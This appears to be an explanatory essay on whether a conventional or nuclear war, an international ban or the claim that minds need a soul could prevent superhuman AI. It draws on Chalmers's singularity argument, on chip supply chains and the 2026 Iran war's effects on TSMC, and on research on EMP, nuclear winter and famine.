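# Would nuclear war, an international ban or the human soul prevent superhuman AI?

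## What it would take to prevent superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is an artificial system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious. Several companies are trying to build one, but there are three common arguments that nobody ever will. The first is that a catastrophic war, most likely a nuclear one, will destroy the means of building it. The second is that states will recognise the danger, ban superhuman AI by treaty and inspect one another to check compliance. The third is that minds depend on a non-physical soul, which no machine can have.

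### The argument that all three oppose

The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would therefore be better at designing machines, and could design even better ones. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

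Chalmers distinguished three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
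4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which means roughly "unless something gets in the way". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI at all. The first is that if the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, then people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior, and a simulation that behaves like a human counts as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to produce it much faster. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Even if intelligence evolves extremely rarely, we would find ourselves on one of the planets where it did, so our existence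 is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning, which companies use to build today's leading systems, is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also thought AI was unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They reasoned that operators can run a program faster, give it more memory and copy it exactly, including its experience, none of which they can do with a person.

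The last step, to AI++, needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can design proportionately more intelligent successors. If a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, intelligence levels off. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that research usually follows this pattern because good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the power of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by adding money and people, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, found the recent evidence more favourable to the thesis. They used a quantity *r*, which exceeds 1 when the growth in research labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and cited estimates between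 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The uncertainty is large, and they conceded that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion.

Superhuman AI, as defined at the start, is at about the level of AI+. It could still arrive even if Thorstad is right about everything above that level.

### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately kept the definition narrow. If it covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

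He sorted defeaters by asking why people fail to do what they are able to do. People who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. So if people who could build AI never do, either circumstances were against them or they were not motivated enough.

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, either disasters or shortages of resources. Chalmers could not rule out that global warfare would end technological progress before AI arrived. He worried less about resources because he thought the foreseeable supply of energy would last for many generations of AI+, even though most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource.

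Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to build superhuman AI, or a will to prevent it. People may lose interest in building AI as it gets closer (disinclination), or some may use legal, financial or military means to stop others (active prevention). AI+ systems might also decline to build successors. An international ban is a motivational defeater, while a nuclear war is a situational one.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeater at all. This ranking is his opinion, without numbers to support it, and it concerns only whether an obstacle would arise. He was more doubtful that one would last, since it was not obvious to him that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government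 would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

### Impossible, or possible and never built

Someone who expects a war or a ban to stop superhuman AI can accept all of Chalmers's premises. In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may well destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied, in effect, that this might or might not happen, but that his conclusion stood either way because he had claimed only that superhuman AI would arrive if nothing prevented it. People who invoke war or a ban are predicting that humans won't build superhuman AI, even though they could.

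The argument from the soul holds that superhuman AI is impossible, whether or not there is a war or a ban. It is a form of human exceptionalism, the claim that humans have by nature a mental capacity that no machine can have. If human-level intelligence requires that capacity, the first premise is false. Chalmers regarded this as perhaps the most important objection to that premise, though he saw little evidence for it.

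The meaning of "intelligence" does bear on the question. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or seeing red. A machine might out-think every living chemist without feeling anything, so the claim that only a soul can feel is not in itself a reason to doubt that a machine could do the chemistry. For his argument, Chalmers defined intelligence as behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had experiences. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is also based on cognitive performance and leaves open whether the system has subjective experience.

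Forecasters can define superhuman AI by its performance because they only need to recognise it when it arrives, even if, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues, such definitions give engineers no guidance about what to build. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more serious objection that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and the party making the claim chooses the tasks. The definition used here therefore requires "nearly all intellectual work", which excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and any system that wins mathematics medals but fails at a week-long project. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, reserving "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Superhuman AI,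 which only has to beat the best individuals, would come well before that, so an obstacle has less time to prevent it.

### What goes into a frontier model

To stop people from building superhuman AI, one has to take away something they need to build it. Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, rather than writing it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training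 then refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers, and takes a lot of human labour. The finished model is a very large file of numbers, which anyone who has it can copy.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) provide roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

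A large AI computing cluster is hard to hide and slow to replace. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a capital cost of three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly forty billion dollars. Power and cooling equipment takes years to get, and the few researchers who know how to use these clusters are very well paid.

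Building superhuman AI takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and money, but not in fixed proportions, because better methods can make up for missing chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5. They put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3 a year, which means that matching a given model takes about a third of the training compute it would have taken a year earlier. Multiplied together, the three rates give growth in effective compute of a little over 11 times a year, which they round down to 10 because each estimate is uncertain.

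Other ingredients have substitutes too. Chan and colleagues expect developers' demand for internet text to exceed the supply after 2028, but in mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. AI may also replace researchers. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. If this self-reported trend is real, chips are beginning to do the work of scientists, and losing scientists would matter less than it would have a few years ago.

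### Four tests

Any proposed obstacle to superhuman AI, whether a war, a treaty or a fact about the soul, faces the same four questions:

1. Does it arise before superhuman AI does?
2. Does it remove something that AI development needs?
3. Does it act everywhere?
4. Does it last?

Timing is the easiest to overlook. A war could be the worst event in history and still not prevent superhuman AI if it broke out a year after superhuman AI arrived. There may also be little time left. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate several-month AI research projects by mid-2028.

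The list of ingredients matters because a war or treaty can prevent superhuman AI only by removing something needed to build it. A war can kill millions of people without destroying the chip factories, and a treaty can cap the size of training runs while better methods make smaller runs sufficient.

An obstacle that stops AI work in some places only moves it to others, and one capable country outside a ban, or out of range of a war, may be enough to build superhuman AI. The resources that country would need are changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many AI projects now depend less on large central computing sites, partly because developers can spread training over several sites and partly because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist first, so it spreads existing abilities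 without creating more advanced ones.

To prevent superhuman AI rather than delay it, an obstacle has to last for as long as anyone is left who could build it and might want to. If an obstacle arises in time, removes something essential and acts everywhere, but ends after forty years, it has delayed superhuman AI by about forty years, plus the time people need to resume the work. For people alive during the delay, that could matter more than anything else about the obstacle, but it doesn't mean superhuman AI will never arrive. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive, so a delay of decades would not contradict his conclusion.

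If machines cannot have souls, they lack them already, in every country and permanently, so the soul argument meets the tests of timing, reach and duration. But the lack of a soul would prevent superhuman AI only if a system needs one to do intellectual work better than the best humans do.

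## How a war without nuclear weapons would slow or speed up AI

A war without nuclear weapons could slow AI by cutting off something developers need, but it could also speed AI up, because wars have given computing some of its largest budgets. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on where the fighting is, since a few places supply nearly all of the world's AI chips.

### From lithography machines to money

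Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. It cannot add capacity fast enough to meet demand, according to Investor.bg's *Печалбата на TSMC расте с близо 60% до 18 млрд. долара* (2026), citing Bloomberg. A war outside Europe would leave ASML's factories standing, but the company's output would limit how fast anyone could re-equip the chip factories that the war destroyed.

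Chip factories, or fabs, turn the wafers into processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that Nvidia and others design. It does nearly all of the world's leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. An AI processor also needs very fast memory, and two of the three main memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are in South Korea. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit, and TSMC does nearly all of that in Taiwan too. A war over Taiwan would therefore disrupt both fabrication and packaging, and if it spread to Korea, it would disrupt memory production as well.

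Data centres are more spread out. A disproportionate number are in the United States, but Europe and Asia also have a significant share, so an attacker would have to hit many sites in several countries to make a large difference. Both data centres and fabs draw power from local grids, some of which depend on imported fuel. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, compared with 3% in mainland China.

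Most of the money for AI comes from American technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promised to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Investor.bg. Missiles can't destroy that money directly, but a war that caused a deep recession could reduce it.

### The Iran war as a test case

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Shipping soon mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure held back about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Iranian drones and missiles hit several data centres in the Gulf states.

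In April, Epoch AI predicted that the war would not matter much for AI even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rated the risk as low for Asian fabs, medium to high for Gulf data centres, and high for Gulf investment in AI.

The prediction about fabs was based on TSMC's electricity costs. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total consumption. At the average industrial price of 3.81 Taiwan dollars per kilowatt-hour, that cost about 95 billion Taiwan dollars, or 3 billion US dollars, which Epoch put at under 3% of TSMC's revenue. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% by then. If electricity prices had risen as much, TSMC's extra costs would have been about 2% of its revenue.

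Even at ten times the usual price, electricity would take up only about 30% of TSMC's revenue. The company's operating margin was over 50%, so it could still make a profit. It could also raise its prices. In Epoch's example, Nvidia sells a processor for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000 for it, while the chip costs TSMC about $5,000 to produce. Epoch concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production.

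High profits do not help a company if there is no electricity to buy. Epoch acknowledged that Taiwan and South Korea might have to ration power, but expected them to supply fabs before other industrial customers. It also thought the US government might make sure Taiwan got enough gas, because American companies need Taiwan's chips. Epoch was less confident about helium, but argued that chipmakers could outbid almost everyone else who uses it.

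Epoch distinguished between existing and planned data centres. In a year, an H100, an Nvidia processor, uses about $1,000 of electricity and rents for more than $15,000, so its owner would keep it running even if electricity prices rose a lot. New projects have thinner margins, and Epoch thought that a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some of those in Europe and Asia, though developers might build in the United States instead.

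Epoch thought the loss of Gulf money might be the most important direct effect. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, but total spending on AI might soon pass $1 trillion a year. Epoch warned that a wider regional war or a severe economic crisis could make the whole forecast wrong.

### How the forecast turned out

The closure lasted far longer than most gas buyers had prepared for. The United States and Iran signed a ceasefire memorandum in June, but the United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July (Soha, *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất*, 2026). Qatar shipped 18 cargoes of LNG in the first six months of the war, down from 509 in the same period a year earlier (Business Today, *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels*, 2026).

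By late September, LNG prices in Asia and Europe had nearly tripled from their pre-war levels, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). That rise was much larger than the 70% increase Epoch had seen in April, but still far short of tenfold. By November, LNG loadings in Qatar had recovered to around half of their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

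TSMC kept growing. In April its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that the company had safety stocks and suppliers in several regions, but that higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce its margins (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). UBS analysts expected AI spending to stay insulated "barring a protracted conflict" (quoted in ARY News, 2026, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*).

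Despite the long conflict, TSMC's third-quarter profit was 68.7% higher than a year earlier, its sixth quarterly record in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Its gross margin slipped from 67.7% to 66.4%, but TSMC blamed this mainly on the cost of starting up its newest production process, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

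TSMC's account of what was limiting its supply is better evidence of how the war affected it than its record profits, since a company can profit from a shortage of its own product. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that supply was tight because customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

Helium was a harder test. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Newer chips also need much more helium. In Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*, one industry executive estimated that each wafer takes 8–10 litres of liquid helium for 45-nanometre chips and about 240 litres for the latest, 2-nanometre chips. China's temporary ban on helium exports made the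 shortage worse.

Helium spot prices tripled, and American exports rose 70%, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. The United States became the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

Suppliers did ration some smaller buyers. One supplier limited deliveries to Polar, a Minnesota company that makes chips for cars, servers and the military, and another offered a University of Chicago laboratory half of what it had used the year before. Epoch had expected the makers of AI chips to be among the last to run short.

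Epoch was also broadly right about data centres in the Gulf. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Emirates had planned to put five gigawatts of AI data centres on a single campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials will probably spread most of that capacity over several sites, and are considering air defences and underground buildings.

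Work on the campus's first gigawatt continued. An executive at Khazna, the company building it, said the war had caused no delivery delays (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026), though Khazna has an interest in reassuring customers.

Gulf investors have less income to invest than they expected. According to Cyprus Mail, the International Monetary Fund predicted before the war that Qatar's economy would grow by 6.1% in 2026, but later forecast that it would shrink by 8.6%. Even if Gulf investors have cut their spending on AI, TSMC's order book suggests that other buyers have increased theirs by more.

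The Iran war left the sea routes to East Asia open, so it is a limited guide to other wars. American exporters replaced some of the missing gas and helium by shipping both across the Pacific. Chipmakers paid more but still got their supplies. If China blockaded Taiwan, TSMC might be unable to get gas or helium at any price.

### What a war over Taiwan would take away

TSMC has remained important even though other countries have subsidised their own fabs. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," the market analyst Zavier Wong said in October 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times. Some of those factories are outside Taiwan. TSMC began mass production in Arizona in late 2024, but in 2025 it was still sending advanced AI chips from there to Taiwan for packaging. Its first Japanese fab makes older types of chip. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can make advanced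 processors, but neither has TSMC's record of producing them in large numbers with few defects.

A blockade would disrupt Taiwan's fabs without necessarily destroying them. Taiwan imports its gas by ship and can store only a couple of weeks' supply, so it would soon have to ration electricity. Fabs also need regular deliveries of imported chemicals and spare parts, and foreign engineers to service the machines. If the blockade ended after a few months and the equipment was intact, production could resume fairly quickly.

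An invasion would be much harder to recover from. In a shooting war, one side would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, according to the forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. China would gain little by capturing the buildings, because much of TSMC's advantage is its engineers' knowledge, and the engineers might flee or refuse to cooperate. According to the essay, a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI down.

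Estimates of how long the damage would last vary widely. The essay cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that global microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These figures measure different things, since a competitor could match the quality of TSMC's chips within 20 months and still need many more years to match its output.

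The 15-year figure also comes from 2022, before TSMC produced anything in Arizona, and assumes that the world loses Taiwan's suppliers and skilled workers along with its fabs. It is probably too pessimistic for AI. If the world could make only a fraction of the chips it makes now, AI companies and governments would outbid phone and car makers for them, just as TSMC outbid smaller users of helium.

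China would suffer too, because it relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips. China's own fabs would probably survive unless somebody bombed them, but their chips are not yet competitive. The same essay very tentatively suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead in computing power, so a war could slow everyone down without changing who is ahead.

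### What the chips already installed could do

AI development would not stop as soon as Taiwan's fabs did, because data centres would still have the millions of chips they had already bought. A million chips like those in the previous section's example would provide about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute in 90 days. Companies now use many of their chips to answer customers' questions, but a government that considered AI vital to the war could order them to use more for training.

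Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or threefold from better methods alone. These rates give a rough idea of the delay a war would cause. Suppose that no new chips arrive for 20 months but methods keep improving at the same rate. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 3^(20/12), or about 6. At the normal rate, that growth would take between nine and ten months, so the war would set developers back by ten or eleven months. By the same calculation, 15 years without new chips would cause a delay of nearly eight years.

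Both results depend on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. Some new chips would still come from Arizona, South Korea and China, which would shorten the delay. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so algorithmic progress would probably slow as chips became scarce. Chips also wear out, and almost all of today's stock would fail over 15 years, so the 20-month calculation is much more trustworthy than the 15-year one.

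The importance of the delay would also depend on how close developers already were to superhuman AI. If the installed chips were enough to train a system that could do most AI research, that system could work on improving its own methods, and losing Taiwan might come too late to prevent superhuman AI. The loss would matter far more if superhuman AI needed a hundred times more computing power than anyone had.

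### War as a spur

History gives good reason to think that war speeds up computing. During the Second World War, the British government paid for Colossus, an electronic machine that helped to break German ciphers from 1944. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, because it needed faster calculations for aiming artillery. ENIAC's builders finished it only after the fighting had ended, but it greatly influenced later computers.

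The Cold War did even more for computing because military demand continued for decades. The US Air Force ordered dozens of computers for SAGE, its air-defence network, and IBM gained much of its early experience by building them. In the early 1960s, the Minuteman missile and the Apollo Moon programme bought most of the integrated circuits American companies made. Those orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand and improve production while the circuits were still too expensive for most civilian buyers.

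Military funding hasn't always helped AI as much. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative to build self-driving military vehicles, an automated assistant for pilots and machines to help manage battles. It spent about a billion dollars over ten years and fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence. The methods and hardware of the time weren't good enough, and more funding didn't quickly fix that.

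A government at war today could help AI developers by paying for training runs that no company could justify commercially, approving power stations and data centres without the usual reviews, and relaxing safety rules. It might also combine rival companies' researchers and chips in a single project. The effect could be large if leaders believed AI would decide the war.

Money is probably the least useful of these. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of the $650 billion that the four largest American spenders promised for 2026. The Pentagon also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds in its 2026 fiscal year budget. Ten times that amount would add only about a fifth to the $650 billion.

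Developers also can't turn extra money into chips straight away. TSMC already has more orders than it can fill, and a new fab takes years to build. In the short run, a government that spent more on AI would mostly compete with existing buyers for the same processors. Weapons production would also compete with AI for supplies. During the Iran war the Pentagon asked some contractors to quadruple their output of certain weapons, which a helium executive told CBS News need electronics, fibre optics and helium.

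Military importance also makes AI a target. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive, they would start secret projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project and attack the other country's fabs and data centres. Enough sabotage could delay AI significantly, even if both governments spent as much as they could on it.

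### When each effect would dominate

The factories that built ENIAC, the SAGE computers and the Minuteman circuits were in the United States, beyond the reach of the fighting, so governments could spend heavily on an intact industry. A war over Taiwan would put chip factories within reach of the fighting, but one that left the chip industry alone could speed up AI in a similar way. The Iran war left the industry alone, and so far it has made little visible difference to AI in either direction, because companies were already buying every advanced chip that TSMC could make.

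If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, then for the first two or three years the loss of chip production would almost certainly slow AI more than wartime funding sped it up. Governments couldn't buy chips that nobody could make, so at best they could use the existing ones differently. After that, wartime funding would begin to help by paying for new fabs in safer places, which governments have already begun to fund. They might keep paying after the war ended, as the United States did during the Cold War. Once all those fabs were running, the world might have more chipmaking capacity than it would have had without the war.

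The net delay would most likely be one to several years. It could approach a decade if the war also drove away most of Taiwan's engineers or spread to South Korea. Neither delay would come close to preventing superhuman AI. ASML, Intel and many of the engineers who understand chipmaking are thousands of kilometres from Taiwan, and both the United States and China would have a stronger reason to rebuild after such a war. To stop AI permanently, a conventional war would have to ruin the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China, Europe and the United States, and keep all of them from recovering.

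## What a nuclear war would destroy and how long rebuilding would take

A large nuclear war could ruin the chip industries of Asia, Europe and the United States within a day, but survivors could probably rebuild them eventually. No known study has estimated how long such a war would delay AI, so any estimate has to be inferred from research on famine, damaged economies and the chip industry.

### Warheads and targets

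The blast from a nuclear explosion flattens buildings, and the heat starts fires kilometres away. An explosion near the ground also throws up radioactive dust, called fallout, much of which lands downwind within a day. Two weeks after the explosion, the fallout's radiation is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour.

For countries far from the fighting, the number of burning cities matters more than the total number of warheads. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, sets out four plausible wars for other researchers to model. In the three larger ones, countries use about half of their available weapons and aim most of them at military targets.

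| War | Warheads | In or near cities | Explosive power in or near cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| India–Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 0.4 megatons |
| United States–China | 400 | 180 | 84 megatons |
| United States–Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 88 megatons |

A megaton is the explosive power of a million tonnes of TNT, or about 67 Hiroshima bombs. The war with China involves a fifth as many warheads as the war with Russia, but it hits cities with almost the same explosive power. The committee gave no probabilities and warned that the real numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half as high.

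### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space can damage electrical equipment across a continent without knocking down any buildings. Its gamma rays strip electrons from air molecules 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground. Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, making them give off a burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse, or EMP. The pulse reaches everything within line of sight of the explosion. For an explosion 400 kilometres up, that is a circle about 2,200 kilometres in radius.

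The electromagnetic burst lasts less than a microsecond and creates high voltages in cables, which can burn out the electronics attached to them. The explosion also disturbs Earth's magnetic field for seconds or minutes, much as a solar storm does, and this drives currents through long power lines. Those currents can overheat the large transformers that connect the lines. Utilities keep few spares, and a new transformer often takes more than a year to arrive.

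Most of the direct evidence on how high-altitude nuclear explosions damage electrical equipment comes from tests in 1962. The United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Several satellites also failed. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged long telephone and power lines. Modern electronics run on much lower voltages than the equipment of 1962, so they are probably easier to damage.

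In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress concluded that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack could bring the American economy almost to a standstill (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, *Global Nuclear Effects*, 2025). The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, was less pessimistic in 2019. It expected one high-altitude nuclear explosion to black out several states, but not to destroy many large transformers. Nobody has tested a nuclear EMP on a modern national grid, so both conclusions rely on models and on tests of individual components.

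An EMP attack would probably stop data centres by cutting off their power. Many of the chips inside could survive, because metal buildings and cabinets block part of the pulse. If engineers restored the grid within months, AI developers might lose only about a year. If the blackout lasted much longer, water supplies and food deliveries would fail, and nobody would prioritise AI development.

### How burning cities could cause a famine

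Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. It would happen in five steps:

1. Heat and broken gas pipes start fires across a city. With enough fuel, the fires merge into a firestorm, which sends up a tall column of hot air.
2. The column carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out soot in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
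3. The soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and lifts the soot higher. Winds then spread it around the world.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall decreases.
5. Crops grow slowly, freeze or fail.

Soot and nitrogen oxides would also destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which the world loses about 40% of its ozone after a regional war and 75% after a global one. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues found in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (2026) that fires from small wars in the tropics could destroy more ozone than fires from large wars farther north.

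The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The 5 to 47 Tg cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the 150 Tg case represents a war between the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Power of each | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the next year |
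|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the 5 Tg case, the world's main crops produce 7% fewer calories over the first five years, the largest drop since records began in 1961. In the 150 Tg case, production falls by about 90%, and the average temperature over farmland drops by as much as 14.8 °C.

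The last column shows how many people the remaining food could not support, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half the grain that now feeds livestock. Some people in each country would get enough to live on and the rest would get nothing.

Those assumptions strongly affect the results. If people shared food equally across countries, wasted none and ate all the grain grown for animals, everyone could survive even the 47 Tg case. The model leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, which could save lives. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage, which would add to the deaths.

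### How much soot would rise

Researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), two research groups reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of war because they made different assumptions about the fires.

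*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in detail. It found that most of the soot stayed low enough in the atmosphere for rain to soon wash it out. In the study's main case, the fires produced about 3 Tg of soot, but only 0.2 Tg reached the stratosphere, which is too little for a nuclear winter.

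Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, that the winds were too strong, and that the simulation was too short and ignored the heat released when water vapour condenses in a rising plume. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team added much more fuel. Soot production rose to about 24 Tg, but still only about 1.5 Tg reached the stratosphere.

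The Los Alamos team accepted that condensation needed more work, and this proved to be an important weakness. In 2022 Tarshish and Romps found that heat from condensation could lift a firestorm's plume into the stratosphere when a dry plume would stop lower. Their result suggests that the Los Alamos estimate is too low for cities that have firestorms, but it does not show how many modern cities would have one.

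Other climate models suggest that the cooling might be shorter or weaker than Xia and colleagues assumed. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), the soot affects sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) put 12 to 24 Tg of soot into a Canadian climate model, and more than two-thirds of it came down within a year. In the simulation, the world was still 0.2 to 0.6 °C cooler than normal six to fifteen years after the war, but this was a preprint, and the model represents the stratosphere only coarsely.

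Critics of the nuclear winter hypothesis mostly work at weapons laboratories, while its proponents are mostly at universities and civilian agencies. Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their research. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong about how high smoke rises. The National Academies largely avoided choosing between the groups and did no modelling of their own. They concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the harvest, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. A United Nations panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027.

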